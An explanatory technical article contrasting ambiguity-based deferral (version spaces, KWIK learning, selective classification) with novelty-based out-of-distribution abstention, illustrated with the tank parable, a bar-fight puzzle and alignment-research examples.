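# Deferring on ambiguity versus abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

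## Two reasons for a learner to hold back

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new inputs, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or a message is spam. By default it labels every input, even when the examples provide almost no information about it. Some classifiers can instead decline to answer and pass the input to a person or a slower test. Declining some inputs is meant to reduce mistakes on the rest, which suits fields such as medical diagnosis, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a missing one.

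A learner may decline to label a new input for two different reasons. Several rules may fit all the examples yet give the input different labels, or the input may be unlike any of the examples. These reasons are easily confused because the rules that fit the examples often disagree on unusual inputs. But either can occur without the other, so a learner that acts on only one of them will label some inputs it should have left alone.

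A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule that maps every input to an output. The *consistent hypotheses* are those in the learner's set that fit all its training data, and together they form the *version space*. In *ambiguity-based deferral*, a learner holds back because consistent hypotheses give different outputs for an input. In *novelty-based abstention*, it holds back because the input is too unlike its training data, whether or not the consistent hypotheses agree.

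### The tank parable in numbers

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells the stock illustration, a story about tanks. The US Army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does so well on so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. The network has learned to measure brightness, because every Soviet tank in the photographs stood in sunshine and every American tank stood under cloud.

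This probably never happened. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of contradictory versions. Some put the tanks in sunny photos and others in cloudy ones, and in some the network sorts real tanks from plywood ones. The essay traces the story's likely origin to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Taylor and colleagues took the story from a 1992 article by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, but the passage quoted from that article in the blog post *Detecting Tanks* calls it a "legend" and concerns woods with and without tanks. Taylor and colleagues also report a case that Tom Dietterich told them about from his own laboratory, where people had prepared microscope slides of different types of bugs on different days, and a classifier learned to sort the bugs by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

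The tank story is still useful as a parable, and describing each photograph with two numbers makes it exact. The first number represents shape, positive for a Soviet outline and negative for an American one, and the second represents brightness, positive for sun and negative for cloud. The training set has two points: (1, 1), labelled "Soviet", and (−1, −1), labelled "American". The learner has two hypotheses. The shape hypothesis outputs "Soviet" when the first number is above zero and "American" otherwise, and the brightness hypothesis applies the same rule to the second number. Both hypotheses fit both training points, so both belong to the version space, and the data favour neither.

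The learner could use either of two rules for holding back. The distance rule blocks any input whose straight-line distance from every training point is more than 3. The disagreement rule blocks any input that the two hypotheses label differently. The learner now receives four new photographs.

| Input | What it shows | Distance to nearest training point | Shape hypothesis | Brightness hypothesis | Distance rule | Disagreement rule |
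|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.9) | Soviet tank in sun | 0.2 | Soviet | Soviet | answers | answers |
| (10, 10) | Soviet tank, extreme in both features | 12.7 | Soviet | Soviet | **blocks** | answers |
| (1, −1) | Soviet tank under cloud | 2 | Soviet | American | answers | **blocks** |
| (8, 8) | Sunlit farm vehicle | 9.9 | Soviet | Soviet | **blocks** | answers |

The distance rule lets through the cloudy Soviet tank, the input the parable is meant to warn about. The learner then labels it using whichever hypothesis it happened to settle on, and if that was brightness, the label is "American". The disagreement rule blocks this photograph and no other. It correctly labels the extreme Soviet tank, on which the distance rule abstains unnecessarily. But only the distance rule prevents a mistake on the farm vehicle, which both hypotheses wrongly label "Soviet" because neither has an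 output for things that aren't tanks.

No threshold makes the distance rule block the cloudy tank but answer the extreme one, because the cloudy tank is closer to the training data, at a distance of 2 against 12.7. The disagreement rule has no threshold to tune, but it depends heavily on which hypotheses the learner starts with. Suppose the learner also starts with a third hypothesis, which outputs "Soviet" only when the shape number lies between 0 and 5. It fits both training points and outputs "American" at (10, 10) and (8, 8), so the disagreement rule now blocks three of the four photographs and answers only the near copy of a training point. With enough hypotheses like this one, disagreement starts to behave like a measure of distance.

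### The vocabulary of rejection

Anyone who looks these rules up will find the same words attached to different things. The broadest term is "selective classification", which El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted for any classification with a reject option, a subject they trace back to a 1957 paper by Chow. In their definition a selective classifier is a pair of functions (*f*, *g*). The function *f* supplies a label, and *g*(*x*), a number between 0 and 1, is the probability that the classifier outputs that label instead of rejecting the input *x*. Two quantities describe how well the pair does. *Coverage* is the average of *g* over the inputs, or more simply the share of inputs that the learner answers. *Risk* is the average loss on the answered inputs alone:

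risk = E[loss(*f*(*X*), *Y*) · *g*(*X*)] / coverage

If the four photographs count equally, the disagreement rule has a coverage of 3/4 and a risk of 1/3, the farm vehicle being its one error. The distance rule has a coverage of 1/2, and a risk of 0 if the learner settled on shape or 1/2 if it settled on brightness. (Four hand-picked inputs say nothing about which rule does better in general.)

The definition doesn't specify how the classifier chooses what to reject, so a disagreement rule counts as selective classification. El-Yaniv and Wiener's own strategy is such a rule. It uses any hypothesis from the version space as the classifier and rejects every point on which the hypotheses in that space disagree. Khosravani (2026) develops this idea in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, with a method that outputs a label only when every hypothesis that fits the labels and satisfies certain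 smoothness constraints would give the same one. Khosravani notes that the method guarantees agreement but that correctness needs further conditions, and the farm vehicle shows why.

Current usage tends to be narrower. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) define a selective classifier as a model that answers when a confidence score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. A disagreement rule can be made to fit this definition by scoring unanimity as 1 and dissent as 0. But a popular choice of score is the probability that a single trained model assigns to its top label. A method that uses this score is *confidence-based rejection*, which differs from both rules in the table.

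The tank example shows how large the difference is. Suppose the learner has settled on brightness and gives "Soviet" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−3*b*)), where *b* is the brightness number. Its top label then gets a probability of about 0.94 on the near copy, 0.95 on the cloudy Soviet tank, and almost exactly 1 on both the extreme tank and the farm vehicle. With a threshold of 0.9, the learner would label all four. A threshold strict enough to reject the cloudy tank would also reject the American tank in the training set, because their scores are identical. The model contains no second hypothesis, so its probabilities don't reflect that the answer depends on brightness.

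The other common scheme divides rejections by cause. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx et al., 2024) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström et al., 2025) restates the scheme this way: ambiguity rejection covers inputs in regions where classes overlap or some training labels are wrong, commonly near the boundary between classes. Novelty rejection covers inputs from regions with little or no training data, because the distribution has shifted or because such inputs are rare.

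"Ambiguity" in this sense covers much more than disagreement among hypotheses. If photographs are so blurred that Soviet and American tanks produce them equally often, a learner that had the correct rule and no other hypothesis would still get half of them wrong. This is *label noise*, uncertainty about an input's label that remains even when the correct rule is known. Rabanser and Papernot give it a separate term in their accounting of errors, distinct from the limits of the model and changes in the data. The difference matters when the learner asks a person for a label. A label for the cloudy Soviet tank eliminates the brightness hypothesis and so settles how to classify every later tank photographed under cloud, whereas a label for a blurred photograph doesn't help with the next one.

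The survey's categories do not fit ambiguity-based deferral neatly either. The cloudy Soviet tank lies in a region of the feature space with no training data, so by the wording above it could count as novel, even though the danger comes from two hypotheses that fit the data but disagree about the tank.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show how a single procedure can reject inputs for either ambiguity or novelty. They use conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels and does not involve a version space. The method pairs the input with each possible label and computes the share of examples that look at least as strange as that pair. This share is the label's p-value, and the method keeps every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen level ε. With two classes, the set can hold two labels, one or none, and the classifier answers only when it holds one. At ε = 0.05, an input with p-values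 of 0.40 and 0.30 keeps both labels, so it is rejected as ambiguous. An input with p-values of 0.03 and 0.01 keeps neither, so it is rejected as novel. The category also depends on ε. At ε = 0.35 the first input keeps one label and gets an answer, and at ε = 0.45 it keeps none and is rejected as novel.

Some papers nest the terms the other way round. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) treats selective prediction as one branch of ambiguity rejection, which it defines as abstaining where mistakes are more likely. It is safer to keep the broad sense from 2010, in which a *selective classifier* is any classifier that may decline to answer, whatever its reason.

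### Ambiguity and conservatism as alignment problems

In research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their operators intend, the two reasons first appeared as separate open problems. Taylor and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed eight research topics. One of them, *inductive ambiguity identification*, concerns how a system could detect that its training data leave a classification badly under-determined, and query a person only then. In their example, the tank story, the learner should recognise that its data contain no Soviet tank under cloud and ask about it. One approach keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and requests labels that will eliminate some of them. For example, the label for a photograph of an American tank in sunshine would eliminate the brightness hypothesis. A strict variant, KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning, answers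 only when the remaining hypotheses agree.

Taylor and colleagues thought this was the same technical challenge as "robustness to distributional change", a problem Amodei and colleagues had posed that year. One proposed remedy for that problem was to detect novel inputs. The comparison is a reasonable description of the goal, since Soviet tanks under cloud are a change from the training data. But it is misleading as advice on when to stop, because a novelty detector of the kind in the table does not flag the cloudy tank.

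The topic of *conservative concepts* starts with systems that produce things rather than classify them. A system that is shown thousands of screwdrivers and asked to make more may produce extremely tiny ones, because they are cheap to make and satisfy the simplest rule that fits the examples. Taylor and colleagues want a concept that excludes such edge cases but still covers more than the training examples. They also suggest connecting the two problems by defining the conservative concept as the set of instances that the learner considers "unambiguously positive".

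Whether that definition gives a conservative result depends on the hypotheses. With shape and brightness alone, the unambiguously Soviet inputs are all the points where both numbers exceed zero, a region that extends without limit and contains the farm vehicle. A number puzzle on Arbital's wiki page *Conservative concept boundary* shows what has to change. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of a concept, and 4, 14 and 28 are not. "All odd numbers" fits, and so do "odd numbers between 3 and 19" and "primes between 3 and 19". If those three make up the version space, the unambiguously positive numbers are the primes from 3 to 19. The learner would then accept 7, 11 and 17 as new instances and ask about 9 and −1. If the version space also includes "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", which fits too, no new number is unambiguously positive. This is presumably why the page specifies a boundary that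 is simple as well as narrow.

The best reason to require resemblance to the positive examples, as well as agreement among hypotheses, comes from a reply in the comments on the Arbital page. The training data may be ambiguous in ways that nobody knows about, and staying very close to the positive examples lowers the chance of error even then. Another comment there suggests that conservative concepts, so far as they are a distinct idea at all, should be approached through ambiguity detection and KWIK learning. In Arbital's example, a machine has seen five burritos and five other objects and must make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. A disagreement rule stops a poisoned burrito only if some hypothesis consistent with the data excludes poison, and a designer who shows the machine a burrito laced with botulinum toxin may still not have excluded ricin. A rule based on closeness to the five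 good burritos doesn't require a list of poisons, but it does require a measure by which a poisoned burrito counts as far away. Since a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical in a picture, Arbital argues that the machine would have to compare the burritos themselves and not their images.

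## Deferring when consistent hypotheses disagree

Ambiguity-based deferral can run as a loop. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses and deletes every one that its training data contradict. For each new input, the learner computes the output of every remaining hypothesis. If the outputs are all the same, it gives that output. Otherwise it defers to a person, who supplies the correct output, and the learner deletes the hypotheses that got it wrong before taking the next input.

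*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) illustrates the loop with the example of a bar. A fight breaks out whenever one regular, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker. The owner wants to predict fights from who is present, but doesn't know which regulars have these roles. With three regulars, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six hypotheses, one for each way to assign the two roles. Let "Ann/Bob" mean that Ann is the instigator and Bob the peacemaker, and suppose this hypothesis is correct.

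| Night | Who is there | Survivors predicting a fight | Survivors predicting no fight | Learner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | none | all six | answers "no fight" | no fight |
| 2 | Ann | Ann/Bob, Ann/Cal | the other four | **defers** | fight |
| 3 | Bob and Cal | none | Ann/Bob, Ann/Cal | answers "no fight" | no fight |
| 4 | Ann and Bob | Ann/Cal | Ann/Bob | **defers** | no fight |

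On the first night the learner answers correctly with no data, because a full bar always includes the peacemaker. After the second night it has received only one reply but can answer for six of the eight possible groups (counting the empty bar). After the fourth night only the Ann/Bob hypothesis is left, so the learner never defers again.

Each deferral eliminates at least one hypothesis, because the remaining hypotheses disagreed and the reply proves at least one of them wrong. The correct hypothesis is never eliminated, and no deferral can occur once it is the only one left, so a set of |*H*| hypotheses allows at most |*H*| − 1 deferrals. Li and colleagues call this procedure the enumeration algorithm. For the three regulars the bound is 5, but the true maximum is 4. Any group that divides the six hypotheses splits them two against four, so the first deferral eliminates at least two, and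 the four or fewer that remain allow at most three more deferrals.

They compare the enumeration algorithm with a memorising learner, which answers only for groups it has already seen and defers on all others. This is the strictest form of novelty-based abstention. With 20 regulars there are 1,048,576 possible groups, and the memorising learner may have to ask about all of them. The enumeration algorithm has 380 hypotheses, so it asks at most 379 times.

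That advantage comes entirely from the small hypothesis set. If the owner included every possible assignment of "fight" and "no fight" to groups, the remaining hypotheses would disagree about every unseen group, and the enumeration algorithm would defer on exactly the same groups as the memorising learner.

### The KWIK conditions

KWIK learning, the general framework that Li and colleagues define, is easiest to describe as a game. The learner knows the hypothesis set *H*, a tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ. An adversary picks the correct hypothesis *h*\* from *H* and then presents inputs one at a time, in whatever order is most awkward for the learner. For each input *x* the learner outputs either a value *ŷ* or "don't know". Two conditions apply:

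- Every value must be accurate, meaning |*ŷ* − *h*\*(*x*)| ≤ ε. One inaccurate value fails the entire run, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
- The number of "don't know" outputs over the run must stay within a bound *B*(ε, δ), preferably one that grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe *H*.

Always deferring would meet the first condition, and always guessing would meet the second. The learner receives feedback only after it says "don't know".

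The framework came out of reinforcement learning, where a learner's own choices determine what data it gets. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent repeatedly travels from a start to a destination by one of three routes. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three features, and the agent knows the features but not the weights. It first takes the middle route, which costs 13 in total, and observes that a stretch with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with features [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Ordinary regression could fit these data with the weights [1, 1, 1]. Using those weights, the agent would estimate that both other routes cost 14, so it would take the middle route forever, although the top route really costs only 12.

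A KWIK learner instead works out which costs the data settle. The agent has never travelled a stretch with features [0, 1, 1], but those features equal [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so the cost must be 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. The cost of a stretch with features [0, 0, 1] could still be anything, so the learner outputs "don't know", and the agent tries the top route to find out. There are infinitely many weight vectors, too many to list and delete, but linear algebra does the same job, and with *d* features the learner defers at most *d* times. (This agent treats "don't know" as a reason to go and look. In a setting where a bad outcome is irreversible, the same output would be a reason to stay away.)

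KWIK also has versions for noisy feedback, which separate ambiguity from label noise. Suppose the learner has to predict the probability that a coin of unknown bias lands heads. If it could observe the probability itself, one "don't know" would be enough. Since it sees only individual tosses, it needs about (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) of them, or 185 for a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%. After that it stops deferring, even if the coin is fair and the next toss is unpredictable. Likewise, it would stop deferring on the blurred tank photographs once it had established that half of them show Soviet tanks, because "0.5" would then be an accurate answer.

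In the linear case, noise raises the bound on deferrals from *d* to roughly *d*³/ε⁴, and the increase is greater for larger problems. Strehl and Littman's algorithm, which achieves this bound, defers partly according to how many earlier samples lie close to the new input, so its disagreement-based rule also depends on familiarity.

### Why unanimity can guarantee zero errors

El-Yaniv and Wiener's consistent selective strategy answers only where the version space is unanimous. It suits a learner that trains once, on *m* labelled examples, and gets no replies afterwards. The inputs it answers form the *agreement region*. The strategy makes no errors if the training labels are right and the correct rule is one of the learner's hypotheses, an assumption called realizability. The correct rule then fits the training data, so it belongs to the version space, and wherever the version space is unanimous,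 its answer is correct.

No other strategy with this guarantee can answer more inputs. A strategy that answered more would have to answer some input on which two consistent hypotheses, *h*₁ and *h*₂, disagree. If it gave the output of *h*₁, it would be wrong whenever *h*₂ was the correct rule. The training data can't rule out *h*₂, since *h*₂ fits them too. Such a strategy may well be right most of the time, but it isn't guaranteed to make no errors.

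The learner can apply the strategy without listing the version space. El-Yaniv and Wiener's "lazy" version adds the new input to the training set with one label, checks whether any hypothesis fits the enlarged set, and then repeats the check with the other label instead. If both checks succeed, as they do for the Soviet tank under cloud, the learner rejects the input. For linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, each check is quick to compute.

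How much such a learner answers is a separate matter. For a finite hypothesis set no larger than the number of possible inputs, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

coverage ≥ 1 − (|*H*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

With 20 regulars at the bar and δ = 0.05, ten thousand labelled nights guarantee coverage of at least 97.3%. A hundred nights guarantee nothing, because the lower bound on coverage is negative. After the same hundred nights, a learner that picks any consistent hypothesis and always answers has an error rate of at most (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))/*m*, which is 8.9%. Guaranteeing zero error takes much more data because the number of hypotheses enters the coverage bound directly and the error bound only through its logarithm. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct cases in which no learner with the zero-error guarantee could do better, apart from constant factors.

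Coverage can be much lower, even zero, when the hypothesis set is infinite. In another of their constructions, the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, one for each class, and the hypotheses are all the straight lines in the plane. For any finite training set, the agreement region meets the arcs only at isolated points, so a new input almost certainly falls outside it, even though it comes from the same arcs as the training inputs.

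Coverage can be higher under more favorable input distributions. If the inputs come from a fixed number of Gaussian clusters, coverage approaches 1 as the training set size *m* grows, with a shortfall of order (log *m*)^(*d*²)/*m* for *d* features. With ten features the exponent is 100, so the bound is of little practical use, although actual coverage could be far higher than it guarantees.

### What the guarantee needs

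The zero-error argument applies to each input separately, regardless of where it came from, so test inputs can be rare, strange or chosen by an opponent. Taylor and colleagues give the example of Soviet forces who learn about the tank classifier and start disguising their tanks as American ones. A guarantee that assumed similar training and test data would no longer hold, but the KWIK guarantee would still hold, provided a correct hypothesis was in the set. Only the coverage bound requires test inputs to be drawn in the same way as the training inputs, so if the inputs change, the learner may defer on nearly all of them.

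If realizability holds, then, it is a waste to abstain on an input merely because it is unfamiliar, as the distance rule did with the extreme Soviet tank. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that any rejection rule can only improve by accepting everything in the agreement region. They tried this with the usual rule for linear classifiers, which rejects inputs close to the decision boundary, and got a better trade-off between risk and coverage. (How far agreement extends beyond the data is a matter of geometry and depends on the hypotheses.)

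The argument fails without realizability, and the learner may be unable to detect the problem. Suppose that Ann and Bob are both instigators and there is no peacemaker, which none of the six hypotheses allows. The learner asks about Ann alone, and since there was a fight, it keeps Ann/Bob and Ann/Cal. It then asks about Ann and Bob together, and since there was a fight again, it keeps only Ann/Cal. From then on it answers every night without asking, and it is wrong for four of the eight possible groups, including Bob on his own.

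The enumeration algorithm checks for this. If the learner has deleted every hypothesis, the correct rule cannot have been in the set. But when there are only two possible labels, the check cannot succeed during the loop. The learner receives a label only on nights when the surviving hypotheses disagree and it outputs "don't know". Some survivors predicted one label and some the other, so some remain whichever label it receives. The KWIK definition requires the bound on "don't know" outputs to hold even when the correct rule is missing, so the learner must eventually stop asking, whether or not it has learned anything true.

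A wrong label does similar damage. If someone reports a fight that never happened, the learner may delete the correct hypothesis, and the basic procedure has no way to restore it. The noisy versions of KWIK avoid this by collecting many observations before ruling a hypothesis out, but they still assume that some hypothesis in the set gives the correct probabilities.

### Allowing some mistakes

The strict rule is impractical for some very simple problems. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) consider a problem where each input is *n* binary digits and exactly one of the possible inputs is positive. Until a KWIK learner has seen the positive input, it must defer on every new input, up to 2^*n* − 1 times. A learner that may make one mistake never has to defer, because it can answer "negative" every time until it is wrong.

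Their general method tolerates a fixed number of mistakes, *k*. With 10,000 hypotheses, two labels and one permitted mistake, the learner gives the majority's answer if fewer than 100 of the remaining hypotheses disagree with it, and otherwise defers. Each deferral eliminates at least 100 hypotheses, so there can be at most 100 deferrals before the first mistake. A mistake leaves only the hypotheses that disagreed with the majority, so the strict rule then needs fewer than 100 further deferrals. The total is at most 200, compared with 9,999 when no mistakes are allowed, and adjusting the threshold along the way lowers it to about 141. The general bound is (*k* + 1)|*H*|^(1/(*k*+1)), which gives 40 deferrals for the same 10,000 hypotheses when three mistakes are allowed.

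This is a very good trade if mistakes are only somewhat worse than questions. However, Sayedi and colleagues have to assume that the learner finds out the correct label after every input, even those it answered, because otherwise it couldn't learn from its mistake. The method also gives no control over which input the learner gets wrong. In the example with a single positive input, the learner always gets that input wrong, so if it were the poisoned burrito from Arbital's example, the learner would declare it safe.

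### Relaxing realizability

Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, drop the assumption that some hypothesis is exactly right and let the best one be off by a certain amount. They show that an efficient learner of this kind still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels a person has to supply may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when all the hypotheses are linear. This is a serious drawback for a system meant to query people only when necessary.

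*Agnostic Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2011) presents an agnostic counterpart to the consistent selective strategy. If the learner may abstain on a region of its choice, it can match the performance of the best hypothesis in its set on the remaining inputs, and under suitable conditions that region shrinks as the data grow. But the best hypothesis can still be wrong, as the shape hypothesis is about the farm vehicle, and a learner that matches it perfectly will make the same mistake.

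### From exact sets to ensembles

Efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple hypothesis sets, such as small finite ones and low-dimensional linear ones. The post *Reliable prediction* gives an example with 100 experts, in which the learner answers when all the experts with good records give probabilities within ε of one another, and defers otherwise. A neural network with millions of weights has too many possible settings to compare this way. The usual substitute is to train an ensemble of several models on the same data and use their disagreement as a proxy for disagreement among all consistent hypotheses.

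*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this step with eight labelled points in a plane and four models that fit them. The models' boundaries put a new point on different sides, so the learner asks for its label. Four models were enough to reveal the ambiguity because the disagreement was widespread. Agreement among all four would have been much weaker evidence that the label was unambiguous.

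Suppose 10% of the consistent hypotheses, weighted by how likely training is to produce them, label an input differently from the rest. Four independently drawn models will all agree on the label about 66% of the time, and ten will about 35% of the time. The learner would need 29 models to have a 95% chance of detecting the disagreement, or 299 if the minority were 1%. The exact rule defers in both cases because one hypothesis that disagrees is enough. An ensemble therefore loses the zero-error guarantee even when realizability holds.

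These figures also make the method look better than it is, because they count only hypotheses that training produces. Taylor and colleagues expect a classifier to learn very simple boundaries, such as brightness. If every network in an ensemble does so, they will all classify the Soviet tank under cloud as American. Adding networks won't help if training never produces the shape hypothesis. Finding a hypothesis that disagrees may require a deliberate search, which is the idea behind Rejectron, an algorithm that looks for disagreement on unlabelled test inputs.

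Yet applying the exact rule to large networks would be no better. A large network can usually fit its training data together with one new input under either label, so the lazy test would make it defer on almost everything it hadn't seen before. An ensemble can answer new inputs only because training favours some consistent hypotheses over others, but this preference can also hide disagreement that should make the ensemble defer.

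## Abstaining when an input is unlike the training data

Novelty-based abstention replaces the set of hypotheses with a measurement of how unusual an input is. Researchers usually call this out-of-distribution detection, and most of their methods follow the same four steps:

1. Choose a representation, which turns each input into a list of numbers called features.
2. Choose a score that rises as the features get further from those of the training data, or as training data become sparser around them.
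3. Run the score on familiar inputs and set a threshold that only a small share of them exceed.
4. Refuse every new input that scores above the threshold.

For images, the features usually come from the classifier itself, a neural network that processes an image in layers. The second-to-last layer outputs a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, which serve as the features. The last layer uses them to compute a score for each class.

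The designer sets the threshold by choosing α, the share of familiar inputs they are willing to refuse. For a distance score, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes sorting the distances of the *n* reference inputs and taking the one in position *n*(1 − α) as the threshold. With 10,000 reference inputs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 9,500th distance. This step uses only familiar inputs, so the designer knows roughly how many of them the rule will refuse but has to test it on unfamiliar inputs to find out how many it accepts.

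Two measures summarise such tests. *FPR@95* is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. *AUROC* is the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Three ways to score an input

The simplest score is the distance to a nearby training example. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature vector to length 1 and measure how far the new vector *z* is from its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the training set:

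*r*ₖ(*z*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

With *k* = 1 and no rescaling, this is the distance rule from the tank example. Sun and colleagues use *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, so one odd training image can't make the inputs near it count as familiar.

The Mahalanobis score, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied to neural networks, measures distance from the centre of each class instead. It takes the smallest of these distances:

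*M*(*z*) = min over classes *c* of (*z* − μ_*c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_*c*)

Here μ_*c* is the average feature vector of class *c*, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features vary within a class. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to differences in directions where familiar inputs vary a lot.

Estimating a covariance for the tank example would take more photographs, so suppose the Soviet tanks centre on (1, 1) and the American tanks on (−1, −1). Within each class, shape has a variance of 1, brightness has a variance of 0.25, and the two vary independently. Σ⁻¹ then multiplies squared shape differences by 1 and squared brightness differences by 4. The Soviet tank under cloud, at (1, −1), differs from the Soviet centre by (0, −2), so its squared distance from that centre is 0 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 16. It differs from the American centre by (2, 0), so its squared distance from that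 centre is 4 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 4. Its score is the smaller of the two, 4.

If the features within each class follow a Gaussian distribution, about 5% of familiar photographs score above 6. A threshold of 6 therefore lets the cloudy Soviet tank through, as an American tank with a slightly odd outline. The straight-line distance to both centres is 2, so the outcome depends entirely on the variances. Had shape also had a variance of 0.25, the score would have been 16 and the rule would have refused the tank. (The extreme tank at (10, 10) scores 405 and the farm vehicle 245, so the rule refuses both.)

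The third kind of score comes from a generative model, which is trained to describe how the inputs are distributed. If the model assigns *x* the probability density *p*(*x*), the score is −log *p*(*x*), and the learner abstains on inputs with low density. For a single Gaussian, this score equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the Mahalanobis score amounts to a density score under a model with one Gaussian per class. Larger generative models can estimate densities for whole images.

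### Chow's rule and the softmax threshold

Confidence-based rejection looks similar in use, since it also compares a score with a threshold, but the score measures something else. It goes back to a rule that Chow derived from costs. Hendrickx et al. write *C*_c, *C*_r and *C*_e for the costs of a correct answer, a rejection and an error. If the top label has probability *p*, answering costs *p* *C*_c + (1 − *p*) *C*_e on average, so a learner that wants the lowest expected cost should answer only when

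*p* ≥ (*C*_e − *C*_r) / (*C*_e − *C*_c)

If correct answers are free, a referral costs 1 and an error costs 10, the threshold is 0.9.

The rule is optimal when *p* is the true probability. A neural network only estimates *p*, usually from its class scores *f*₁, …, *f*_*K* with the softmax formula, *p*_*k* = e^(*f*_*k*) / Σ_*j* e^(*f*_*j*). These estimates always add up to 1 across the available labels, and the formula does not measure how far the input is from the training data.

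Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a ReLU network can assign one class a probability close to 1 even when the input is far from the training data. The units in a ReLU network pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. A straight line away from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to the distance, and softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 1. This happens in almost every direction, unless two classes have exactly the same weights in the region. No confidence threshold below 1 will screen out such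 inputs once they are far enough away. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, only moves the problem further out.

In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each unit responds only near a stored training point, so all the scores fade far from the data and each of the *K* classes gets a probability of about 1/*K*. Chow's rule would then refuse the input. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gets a comparable guarantee for ReLU networks by adding a class whose probability dominates the others far from the data. The original theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to photographs, whose pixel values are bounded.

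In experiments on photographs, distance scores still often beat softmax confidence, but their results depend heavily on what the unfamiliar inputs are. Sun and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 classifier on five outside image collections. On average, the softmax threshold let through 57.7% of the outside images, the Mahalanobis score 37.9% and the nearest-neighbour score 29.2%. The Mahalanobis score varied widely between collections, letting through only 6% of one but 83.5% of Places365, a set of scenes, on which the softmax threshold did better with 62.5%. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for a Mahalanobis variant and 0.71 for softmax confidence in one comparison.

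### "Unlike" depends on the representation

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough criticism of these methods. In one experiment, they trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it labelled 95% of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

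A network trained to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks can rely on fur or ears, which dogs share, and training gives it no reason to keep any other features. Any distance computed from its features will then miss the difference between a dog and a cat, even though that difference is easy to see. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* reports a similar error on a smaller scale, in which a detector accepts pictures of stripes because the training classes include zebras.

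Training can also suppress the features that show where an image came from. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, studied classifiers whose training images all come from one kind of source, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. The features that mark an image as a tissue slide are the same for every class, so they don't help with classification, and the network learns to ignore them. For some of these classifiers, standard detectors failed to flag more than half of the images from completely different domains.

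Yang and colleagues then tried features from DINOv2, a large network pretrained without labels on varied images, and got the opposite pattern. These features let through only 1.09% of images from other domains but 81.21% of unseen classes from the same domain. A detector that used them would spot a holiday photograph among tissue slides and miss most tissue types it had never seen. So anyone who wants to refuse "unfamiliar" inputs has to decide which kinds of difference matter before choosing the features, and the distance formula can't make that choice. (Yang and colleagues combine both kinds by training the classifier to preserve some of DINOv2's structure, which lowers the nearest-neighbour FPR@95 on other domains by about 13 points on average.)

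### What an oracle could detect

Li, Lu and colleagues also estimate how much of the error comes from the features and how much from the distance formula. They train a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones using their features. An ordinary detector has no access to the unfamiliar images, so they use the oracle's AUROC as an estimate of the best that any detector could do with the same features. Changing the distance formula would not remove the errors that the oracle still makes.

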